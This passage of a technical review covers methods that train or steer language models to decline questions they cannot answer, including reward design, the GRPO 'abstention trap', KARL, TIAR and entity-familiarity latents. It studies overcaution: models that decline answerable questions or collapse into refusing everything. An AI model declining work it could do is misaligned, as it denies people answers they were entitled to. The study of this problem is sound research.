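The three-valued reward produced the highest score of the three in every column. The correct answers it loses are easiest to see in comparison with the two-valued reward, because the model trained with that reward answers nearly everything. Averaged over the four datasets without passages, Llama lost 0.13 correct answers for each wrong one it avoided and Qwen lost 0.17, whereas declining at random would have lost 0.58 and 0.41. With passages, the models lost just under 0.3, compared with about 1 for declining at random. So the models learned to distinguish questions they could answer from questions they could not.

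The apparent large gain on MuSiQue comes mainly from the models no longer answering, which brings their scores close to zero. When given no passages, Qwen declined about 91% of the questions.

Refusal-aware tuning did worse than the three-valued reward on the same tests. Without passages, a refusal-tuned Qwen averaged 9.8% correct and 11.3% wrong answers, whereas one trained with the three-valued reward averaged 18.6% correct and 12.9% wrong. The gap was wider on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems unlike the training data. The refusal-tuned Llama declined 91.3% of them. The Llama trained with the three-valued reward declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

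Wei and colleagues also tried adding labels made in advance. They marked a question as beyond the model's knowledge if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, then gave a reward of 1 for declining it. The score on CRAG with passages fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes, much like the "dynamic conflict" that Zhu and colleagues found in supervised tuning.

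### Why abstention can take over

Gao and colleagues trained with the same three reward values on Natural Questions and got much less useful models. After training, Llama declined 53.6% of the test questions and answered 34.9% correctly, fewer than it had before. Qwen declined 83.0% and answered 11.9% correctly. In some runs the model declined every question, which they call the "abstention trap".

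An example with a single group shows how this begins. If the group has six wrong answers rewarded −1 and two abstentions rewarded 0, the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each abstention has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73. If the reward for abstaining is lowered to −0.5, the average becomes −0.875 and the standard deviation 0.217, so the advantage is 0.375/0.217, which is still +1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward because the group contains only two different values. If a share $q$ of such a group abstains, each abstention has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ for any reward above that of a wrong answer. The advantage is largest when abstention is rare, and a single abstention among seven wrong answers gets +2.65.

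The size of the reward matters only when the group also contains a correct answer:

| Group of eight | Reward for abstaining | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong | Advantage, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0 | n/a | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.5 | n/a | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | −1 | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0 | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
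| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.5 | +2.50 | −0.58 | +0.19 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | −1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

Gao and colleagues sampled groups of eight responses from both models. Among the groups that influence abstention, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so early training mostly encourages the model to decline.

This is the right lesson for a question that the model truly cannot answer. But a model that gets a question right one time in ten will find no correct answer in more than half of its groups of six attempts, and GRPO then trains it as if it could not answer the question. Making abstention more likely also makes every other reply less likely, including correct ones that were not sampled, as *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes. The model then attempts fewer questions, finds fewer correct answers and is rewarded less often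 for trying. Once all eight replies are abstentions, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and learning stops. This happened to Gao and colleagues' model when each update used only 64 questions.

Wei and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple matching rule. The resulting model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and essentially none correctly, and declined the rest. The rule rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, so it probably made many groups look entirely wrong.

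Collapse is not inevitable. On Natural Questions without passages, Wei and colleagues' Llama answered 43.8% of questions correctly and 30.9% wrongly, while Gao and colleagues' answered 34.9% correctly and 11.5% wrongly. Both used the same base model and the same three reward values, but the training questions differed, and the batches may have too. According to *Honesty Is a Race*, over-abstention under GRPO can be transient or permanent.

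Two other papers also trace the problem to the training method. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theory from which the trap follows mathematically. Its fix resembles a method that always has the model answer and state its confidence, then scores that confidence for accuracy. *EchoSpec* (2026) concerns agents that search for evidence before answering. With a penalty of only 0.1 for wrong answers, a model should decline a question only if its chance of being right is below about 9%, yet standard GRPO raised abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 training steps. The alternative is to subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. In the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, an abstention's advantage would then be 0.75 with a reward of 0 and 0.375 with a reward of −0.5, so the developer's choice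 of reward would again affect the advantage.

### Two ways to adjust the signal

KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, bases the reward for abstaining on the model's group of eight answers to a question. If at least one is correct, correct answers get 1, while wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is correct, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1.

This rule alone does not remove the trap. In the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention still has an advantage of +1.73. When Gao and colleagues used the rule throughout training, Llama declined 50.0% of Natural Questions and answered 36.0% correctly. Training worked better with a first stage in which half of the questions had a two-valued reward, with zero for both wrong answers and abstentions. On those questions, every response in a group without a correct answer gets an advantage of zero, so the model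 has time to improve its answers. The second stage uses the new rule on all questions, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

The table compares the results, as percentages of correct and wrong answers. ARC-Challenge is the multiple-choice science exam used earlier to test CRaFT.

| Test set | Model | Untrained | Two-valued | Three-valued | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama | 38.7 / 55.3 | 56.3 / 43.7 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 |
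| TriviaQA | Llama | 71.6 / 27.1 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 |
| BioASQ | Llama | 55.8 / 43.9 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama | 81.7 / 18.0 | 82.4 / 17.6 | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen | 23.0 / 44.5 | 37.0 / 63.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 | 26.3 / 24.2 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 49.7 / 33.3 | 64.2 / 35.8 | 39.2 / 8.6 | 51.7 / 17.4 |
| BioASQ | Qwen | 43.2 / 35.0 | 60.7 / 39.3 | 25.2 / 7.0 | 43.0 / 21.8 |
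| ARC-Challenge | Qwen | 88.0 / 11.1 | 87.6 / 12.4 | 83.6 / 8.2 | 87.2 / 10.5 |

KARL gave roughly as many correct answers as the untrained models and fewer wrong ones, with a drop of 38.6 points for Llama on Natural Questions. It gave more wrong answers than the three-valued reward in every row, so part of its gain comes from declining less. If the two-valued model is used as a guide to which questions are answerable, the earlier bell-curve assumption gives an AUROC on Natural Questions of about 0.75 with the three-valued reward and 0.76 with KARL for Llama, and 0.75 and 0.73 for Qwen. On the dataset used for training, KARL therefore mostly improved the cut-off for declining. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions better on ARC-Challenge for both models and on BioASQ for Llama, but worse on BioASQ for Qwen.

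The lower cut-off follows from the rule. If a model answers a question correctly only 8% of the time, it has about an even chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts, and when it does, KARL penalizes abstaining on that question. A developer who cares more about errors than about lost answers may prefer the stricter models.

Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a "reliability" score that combines the share of questions answered with the shares of right and wrong answers. A model can raise this score by declining at random. Qwen trained with the two-valued reward scores 37.0 on Natural Questions, but it would score about 47 if it declined a random third of the questions, far above the 26.0 it scores with the three-valued reward. The simple difference between correct and wrong answers doesn't have this defect, and KARL still beats the three-valued reward on it in every row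 but one of the eight, Qwen on Natural Questions.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the three reward values and adjust only the advantage of abstentions, after the division by the standard deviation:

$$A'_{\text{abstain}} = A_{\text{abstain}} + \lambda\,(1 - 2\hat p).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers among the group's attempts, and $\lambda$, which Pan and colleagues set to 1, controls the strength of the adjustment. An abstention loses 1 if every attempt succeeds and gains 1 if every attempt fails. The adjustment comes after the division because changing the reward itself also changes the average, which on hard questions weakens the signal for the rare correct answers. When they tried adjusting the reward directly, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

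TIAR discourages abstention on easy questions but strengthens the incentive to abstain on hard ones. In the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, it raises an abstention's advantage from +1.73 to +2.73. Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 steps on 656 CRAG questions and do not report a collapse.

TIAR's gains on AbstentionBench are too small to show that the adjustment works. With Llama-3.1-8B, TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstention than the three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favorable would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Average accuracy was 72.6 for TIAR and 72.7 for the three-valued reward. In the paper's comparison on six representative datasets, the largest improvement for Llama was 2.1 points, but that dataset is so small that the improvement amounts to one fewer needless abstention.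 With Qwen3-8B, TIAR scored 5.9 points lower on the same dataset. Every figure comes from a single training run, and results got worse at $\lambda = 0.3$ before improving again at 0.5, which suggests that chance differences between runs are larger than the effect.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model is less likely to answer correctly. The developers estimate this likelihood for each question before training. A batch-wide penalty reduces the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards in each group, which would still cancel the differences in reward between questions when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions.

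### How large the abstention reward should be

Outside such groups, the size of the reward for abstaining has a strong effect. Wei and colleagues varied it for Llama on CRAG with passages. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers from 26.9% to 19.4% and correct ones only from 57.7% to 56.6%, a loss of about 0.15 correct answers for each wrong one avoided. Raising it further to 0.5 cut wrong answers to 15.8% but correct ones to 50.5%, a loss of about 1.7 correct answers for each wrong one avoided.

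*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth answer option. The break-even column shows the chance of being right above which answering earns more reward on average than abstaining.

| Abstention reward | Break-even chance | Granite: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen: correct / wrong / declined |
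|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | n/a | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

An abstention reward of −0.5 eliminated abstention in both models, as expected, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Granite's sudden jump in abstention between −0.25 and 0 also makes sense. It gets a little under half of the questions right, so if it can't distinguish those from the rest, its best policy is to decline them all once the break-even chance of being correct reaches 50%. Between −0.5 and 0, it lost 0.76 correct answers for each wrong one it avoided, not much better than the 0.97 it would lose by declining at random.

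Qwen was more selective. As the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0.3, it lost 0.43 correct answers per wrong one avoided, compared with 1.54 if it had abstained at random. But before training, Qwen answered 65.4% of the questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly, which is better than any version trained with a reward of 0 or below. Compared with the untrained model, the version trained at 0.3 lost about one correct answer for each wrong one it avoided. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by ten points or so. The results still show that no single reward suits every model, since a value that works for one can make another stop answering.

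### Models that never try declining

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. On open-ended mathematics problems, the untrained Granite declined 0.03% of the time, so almost none of its groups of eight contained an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25, it answered 66% correctly and declined none. Gao and colleagues had the same problem when they used only the two-valued reward in KARL's first stage. The model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore abstention because there were no abstentions to reward.

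Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned Granite on examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, wrong answers to the mathematics problems fell from 54% to 26% and correct ones from 46% to 35%. Declining at random would have lost about twice as many correct answers per error avoided. Choosing the "I don't know" examples from the model's mistakes worked worse, leaving 21% correct and 34% wrong. They attribute this to the larger number of such examples, which led the model to decline about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning started.

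Another way to elicit abstentions that can be rewarded is to ask for them in the prompt, but this makes the model depend on being asked. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Part of the training data was mathematics problems, a quarter of them unanswerable, including a synthetic set from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Qwen3-4B's abstention on unanswerable mathematics problems rose from 5.5% to 78.1%. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 18.8% while its correct ones rose from 33.7% to 41.2%. In MiMo-7B, the other model in the study, wrong answers dropped steeply in the first 40 steps, and accuracy began to climb only afterwards.

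Accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero in this study when the researchers removed the instruction to say "I don't know" from the test prompts. Half of the training prompts also lacked it, so unfamiliar wording cannot be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that the model rarely or never declined on those training prompts, so GRPO had little or nothing to reinforce. The researchers did not test this. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt.

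Gao and colleagues and Jha and colleagues also kept an instruction to admit uncertainty in their test prompts. Their figures therefore describe models with that instruction, and a chatbot could behave quite differently when users ask questions without it.

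## Steering with features for known and unknown entities

Unlike fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, steering requires finding something inside the model to edit. For questions about people, films and other named things, the best-known candidates are the latents for known and unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues described in November 2024. Adding the direction of an "unknown" latent made the model decline to answer. Other researchers have since repeated parts of this work on newer models and with stricter controls. Their results give more support to the finding that models detect unfamiliar names than to the claim that the latents control whether models decline.

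### Finding the latents

Ferrando and colleagues collected the names of nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They gave the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have had no chat training, unfinished sentences about the attributes of these entities, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the rest.

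This rule gives some protection against lucky guesses. A model may guess a city's country from the sound of its name, but one lucky guess only removes the city from the data. The rule is less strict for films than for players, because films had six attributes and players had three, which gave films more chances to reach two correct answers.

The researchers then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, where the model has read the whole name. For each latent and each type of entity $t$, they computed the share of unknown names on which the latent was active, $f^{\text{unknown}}_t$, and the same share for known names. The separation score of an "unknown" latent is its lowest difference across the four types:

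$$s = \min_t \left(f^{\text{unknown}}_t - f^{\text{known}}_t\right).$$

A latent that is active on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.7 for players. If it scored only 0.2 for songs, its overall score would be 0.2. Taking the minimum rules out latents that respond only to one type of entity, such as obscure athletes. The score for the "known" latent instead subtracts the unknown rate from the known rate. Ferrando and colleagues excluded latents active on more than 2% of random text, then picked the highest-scoring latent of each kind across all layers.

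In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The latents that worked across all four entity types were also in the middle layers, while earlier ones were more specialised. This is probably because the model's early layers merge the pieces of a name into its last token. Before that, the vector at that token may represent "Jordan" better than "Michael Jordan".

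The "unknown" latent was active on the invented name "Michael Joordan" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 titles of songs released after August 2024, later than the models' training data. Across Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the "unknown" latents were active on 53% to 76% of the titles and the "known" latents on 6% to 22%. The "unknown" latents in the two Gemma models missed nearly half of the songs, though some titles may match older songs in the training data.

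Latents of this kind do not seem to respond merely to improbable words, even though the words in obscure names are harder to predict. On ordinary web text, the correlation between a latent's activation and the probability the model had given the token was at most 0.07 in each of the three models.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) measured how well the two Gemma 2 2B latents separate known from unknown names in the original test set. The "known" latent had an AUROC of 0.87 and the "unknown" latent 0.75. Leaving out the half-known names probably inflates both figures.

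### Steering the chat model

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B to steer the chat version, which its developers had trained to decline some questions it could not answer. They turned the sentences into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and used 100 about unknown entities. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

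To steer, they added $\alpha d$ to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message, where $d$ is the latent's direction. They used separate validation questions to choose $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, about twice the norm of the residual stream in those layers. If $d$ is at right angles to the original vector, the sum has a cosine of only 0.45 with the original and 0.89 with $d$, so the later layers receive mostly the latent's direction.

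When steered with the "unknown" latent, the model declined nearly all of the 100 questions, across all four types of entity. When steered with the "known" latent, it declined slightly fewer than it did without steering. For example, the unsteered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but the model steered with the "known" latent made up an answer.

In a further test, Ferrando and colleagues removed the "unknown" direction from the model's weights. For every matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream, with $d$ as a row vector of length 1, they computed

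$$W' = W - W d^{\top} d,$$

which prevents any part of the model from writing along $d$. Refusals fell sharply. For comparison, they also steered with ten randomly chosen latents, using the same layer and strength as for the real ones.

The model's replies about Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, depended on the steering strength. Without steering, it claimed that he was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200 and 300, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, within the range used, it called him a professional soccer player, and from 700 up, many replies began with stray characters.

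The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already declined most of the questions about unknown entities, so Ferrando and colleagues also counted its refusals on known ones. Steering with the "unknown" latent increased refusals and removing its direction from the weights reduced them, but steering with the "known" latent did not reduce them.

Che and Li repeated the steering on Gemma 2 2B with 400 questions about unknown entities and a steering strength of 400. Abstention rose from 33% to 79%, so the hallucination rate fell from 67% to 21%. Their judge, a language model checked against human labels, counted a reply as abstention only if it gave no substantive answer. When they applied the original phrase-matching rule to the same replies, the abstention rate with steering was 92%. So part of the near-perfect refusal rate in the 2024 experiment probably came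 from replies that contained a stock refusal phrase but still answered the question.

These experiments do not measure how many correct answers the model would lose if a developer added the same vector to every question. The main test contained only unknown entities, though the "unknown" latent did make Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Llama's refusal counts on known entities give a partial picture, but they do not show which of the refused questions it would have answered correctly.

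There is also reason to expect steering to make the model decline many questions it can answer. Adding the same vector everywhere raises the latent by about the same amount on every question, so ranking the questions by the latent's value gives the same order as before. This is equivalent to shifting a threshold on that value. Steering could better separate answerable from unanswerable questions only through the way later layers respond to the change.

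### How the latents affect recall

Ferrando and colleagues also examined what the latents do after the model reads a name and before it answers. In a transformer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, giving each earlier token a weight. To find the heads that matter for recalling facts, they saved activations from a prompt about a known entity, inserted them one at a time into a run on an unknown entity, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the known entity's answer.

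They found that early heads gather the name into its last token, and later heads extract facts from there and move them to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one later head in layer 18 promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and another in layer 20 promoted "NBA" and "basketball".

These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" latent at the last token of a known name reduced their attention to that name, and adding the "known" latent to an unknown name increased it. The comparison across many heads used a steering strength of 20 in Llama and 100 in the Gemma models, where inducing refusals had taken at least four times that strength.

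To check whether any large edit would have the same effect, Ferrando and colleagues compared each latent with ten random ones over 100 prompts. The table shows how many of the random latents each one significantly outperformed.

| Model | "Known" latent raises attention | "Unknown" latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

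The weak result for the "unknown" latent in Gemma 2 9B may be due to chance in which latent ranked first, since the second-ranked latent beat 9 of 10 random latents.

This plausibly explains how an unfamiliar name blocks recall, but it does not fully explain refusals. The researchers measured attention on unfinished sentences, whereas they measured refusals on questions to the chat model. Also, a model that fails to extract any facts could still guess instead of refusing.

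The latents had only a small effect when the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B directly, "Are you sure you know the movie ...? Answer yes or no." The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. The "unknown" latent weakened this tendency for known names, and the "known" latent slightly strengthened it for unknown ones.

### Latents that predict wrong answers

Recognising a name is not the same as knowing the answer to a question about it, so Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for latents that predict errors. They used chat models, left out every question the model declined, and read the residual stream at the last token before the reply, after the model had processed the whole question. They ranked latents by how much their activations differed between correct and wrong answers:

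$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{correct}}^2/n_{\text{correct}} + \sigma_{\text{wrong}}^2/n_{\text{wrong}}}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of answers in each group. They again chose the latent whose lowest score across entity types was highest.

In Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, the best latent predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. This latent also activates on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The researchers left out basketball players because the model declined almost all questions about them.

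This latent's AUROC of 0.73 is only slightly better than that of method A in the first section. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a cut-off that caught 60% of the wrong answers would also withhold about 27% of the correct ones. Ferrando and colleagues used the latent to predict errors and did not steer with it.

### Declining as the default

The steering results suggest that an unfamiliar name triggers refusal. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a different mechanism in the company's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper traces how the model's internal features influence one another as it produces a reply. It finds that a circuit that represents being unable to answer is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it.

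Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie*, a popular account of the research, gives two examples. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, Claude replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure by that name, because nothing had suppressed its default of declining to answer. When asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Claude could answer because the features for a familiar name suppressed that default.

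Hallucinations can then occur when a name wrongly suppresses the model's default of declining to answer. A published review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the default even when the model lacks the fact the user wants. If this account is right, a model is more likely to hallucinate about a half-familiar name than an invented one.

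The account also explains why the "known" latent made Gemma invent an answer about Wilson Brown. But other models don't seem to decline by default as much. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined only about a third of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities, and adding the "known" latent did not reduce Llama's refusals.

Some models do not decline by default, according to *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026). Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B never declined in 1,600 answers each to Polish questions about real and invented people and places. Yet a probe on their activations separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. Gemma-4-12B declined in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people but in only 3% of those about real cities. Whether a model declines therefore depends on its training as well as on whether it recognises the name.

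### Whether the model relies on the latents

Even if steering along a direction changes a model's behaviour, the model may not normally use that direction to decide whether to answer. Che and Li tested whether it does by comparing the strength of the edit with the values the "unknown" latent takes without intervention.

The latent's value at the last token of 400 unknown names had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. The published steering raises it to about 118. Che and Li set it either to about 118 or to 15.5, which is high but within the normal range, and changed it only at the last token of the name.

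| Edit | Tokens edited | Latent's value | Abstention on unknown entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published steering | End of name to end of prompt | about 118 | 33.0% → 79.0% |
| Single-token edit, extreme value | End of name only | about 118 | 37.0% → 49.0% |
| Single-token edit, normal value | End of name only | 15.5 | 37.0% → 38.5% |

The change at the normal value is too small to distinguish from zero. Even at the extreme value, editing only the name raised abstention by 12 points, compared with 46 for the published method. The comparison is approximate because the questions were different samples from the same pool, but most of the published effect seems to come from the edits after the name.

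In a second test, Che and Li matched 148 questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones. Gemma 2 2B declined 41 more of the unknown questions than the known ones, a difference of 27.7 percentage points. Che and Li then swapped the latent's value within each pair. If the latent accounted for the whole difference, giving known questions the "unknown" value would make the model decline them as often as unknown ones, and the reverse swap would make it decline unknown questions only as often as known ones.

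They did the same for Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B with a direction computed as the difference between the averages for known and unknown names. The natural difference for Llama was 44.8 points. The table gives the share of the natural difference that each swap reproduced or removed.

| What they swapped | Model | Reproduced in known questions | Removed from unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" latent | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
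| "Known" latent | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Difference of averages | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Difference of averages | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

For the single latents, 12% is a net change of five questions and 20% is a net change of eight, and none of the four results differs reliably from zero. The difference of averages captures more of the signal. In Llama, inserting it nearly reproduces the normal rate of declining, but removing it has little effect, so the model probably has other ways of detecting unfamiliar names. Gemma shows the opposite pattern.

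The method itself can detect strong effects. When Che and Li swapped a set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement in another small model, each swap accounted for about 95% of the natural difference.

Another of their experiments used pairs of names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Using the common name instead of the rare one raised Gemma's accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream from the last token of the common name into the question with the rare name recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the "known" latent lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. That token therefore holds information that helps the model answer, but the "known" latent carries almost none of it.

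Editing a direction at one token may still understate how much the model uses it, because the model can carry the same information at other tokens and layers. When Che and Li tested a direction for refusing instructions, setting it to zero at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it from every layer and token lowered them by 45. This may be why refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues removed the "unknown" latent's direction from all the weights. That edit also affects any other feature whose direction partly overlaps with the latent's, so the latent may not have caused the fall alone.

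### Newer and larger models

Work on other models has mostly confirmed that the signal exists, but steering with it has had mixed results. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger reasoning model. The best latent, in layer 31, separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81. An ordinary probe reached 0.89, but the difference was too small to be reliable in that sample. Steering with that latent alone did not make the model better at choosing which questions to decline.

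Switching off 200 latents together had a much larger effect than switching off 200 random ones, but it raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and cut correct ones from 8% to zero. A comparison with random latents alone would have made the edit look successful. However, the model was already getting very few of these "known" questions right, so this is a poor test of whether an edit preserves knowledge.

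*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) also found, in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, that a direction can detect invented names without controlling how the models respond to them. One direction separated real from invented names perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but it barely changed the models' behaviour, and steering with it made fabrication worse. The study attributes this to a mechanism that copies the name into the reply and overwhelms the signal of uncertainty. The direction that did control refusals was a weak detector. Rotating the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% on a held-out test.

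Two other papers build on the same kind of direction. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder report in *Where Confabulation Lives* that steering with directions for invented facts about unknown entities changed behaviour with little disruption. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses recognition latents in a method for making a model forget chosen subjects.

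Brzezinka's experiment with Gemma-4-12B is the clearest success on a newer model and gives the best indication of the drawbacks. He asked the model in Polish who each of 126 athletes was, of whom 42 were well known, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented. The steering direction was the average activation for the well-known athletes minus the average for the rest, at layer 30. He added it at every token, including those of the reply. The largest vector he added was about 39% of the length of the residual stream, far less than the factor of two used on Gemma 2, though it acted on many more tokens.

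| Athletes | Declined, no steering | Steered towards "familiar" | Steered towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal and often reduced the reply to broken text, so the direction itself matters. But steering affected well-known, obscure and invented athletes alike. Steering towards "familiar" made the model answer questions about 10 more well-known athletes and 61 more obscure or invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" stopped all 32 of the remaining answers about well-known athletes, and could have stopped at most 23 about obscure or invented ones. If those 32 answers were correct, the model lost at least 1.4 correct answers for each hallucination avoided, and declining every question would have lost 1.4.

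Weaker steering would cause fewer refusals on well-known athletes. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the unsteered refusal rates imply an AUROC of about 0.82. Shifting only the refusal threshold to raise refusals on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 90% would then raise refusals on well-known ones from 24% to about 49%. To show better separation, a steering method would have to refuse less often on well-known athletes at the same 90% rate. Brzezinka's experiment cannot show whether his method does this, because he did not grade the steered answers and he computed the direction from the same athletes he tested it on.

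## Steering with a direction for unanswerable questions

A model may be unable to answer a question because it contains an unfamiliar name, or because the passage supplied in the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Lavi and colleagues, whose instruction to reply "unanswerable" worked unevenly, also looked inside Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B for a single direction that marks questions of the second kind.

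Reading the activations along the direction gives a score for deciding whether to decline, and adding the direction to the activations makes the model itself decline. The score was fairly selective, but adding the direction at full strength was not selective at all.

### Building and choosing the direction

Besides the 2,000 test questions, the researchers took 1,200 questions for training and 800 for development from each of the four datasets, half of them unanswerable. Every prompt included the abstain-aware instruction. They recorded the residual stream at every layer for each token between the user's message and the reply, after the model had read the passage and question but before it had written anything. For each layer and token position, the candidate direction is the average activation on the unanswerable training questions minus the average on the answerable ones.

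To choose among the candidates, they added each one at its own layer and position while the model processed the development questions. They then measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". If $p_{\text{un}}^{(i)}$ is that probability for question $i$, the steering score is the average of its log-odds over $K$ questions:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\log p_{\text{un}}^{(i)} - \log\left(1-p_{\text{un}}^{(i)}\right)\right].$$

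If a candidate raises the probability on a question from 10% to 50%, the log-odds rise from −2.2 to 0. The selected candidates came from near the middle of the models, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma.

The average includes answerable questions, so this rule favours whichever vector makes the model decline most, even if it declines everything. Any ability to separate answerable from unanswerable questions comes from how the researchers built the candidate vectors, not from how they chose among them.

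To score a new question, they compute $\phi = h \cdot \hat v$, where $h$ is the question's activation at the chosen layer and position and $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1. They count the question as unanswerable if $\phi$ exceeds a cut-off. They set the cut-off on the development questions, at the point closest to catching every unanswerable question and flagging no answerable one, which weighs the two kinds of error equally. A developer who cared more about not flagging answerable questions could set it higher.

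### How well the score detects unanswerable questions

The table compares the direction with the instruction alone and with a logistic regression classifier trained on the activations. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) had used such a classifier for the same task. F1 is again the macro-F1.

| Dataset | Model | Unanswerable flagged | Answerable flagged | F1, direction | F1, classifier | F1, instruction |
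|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama | 80.3% | 14.8% | 82.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
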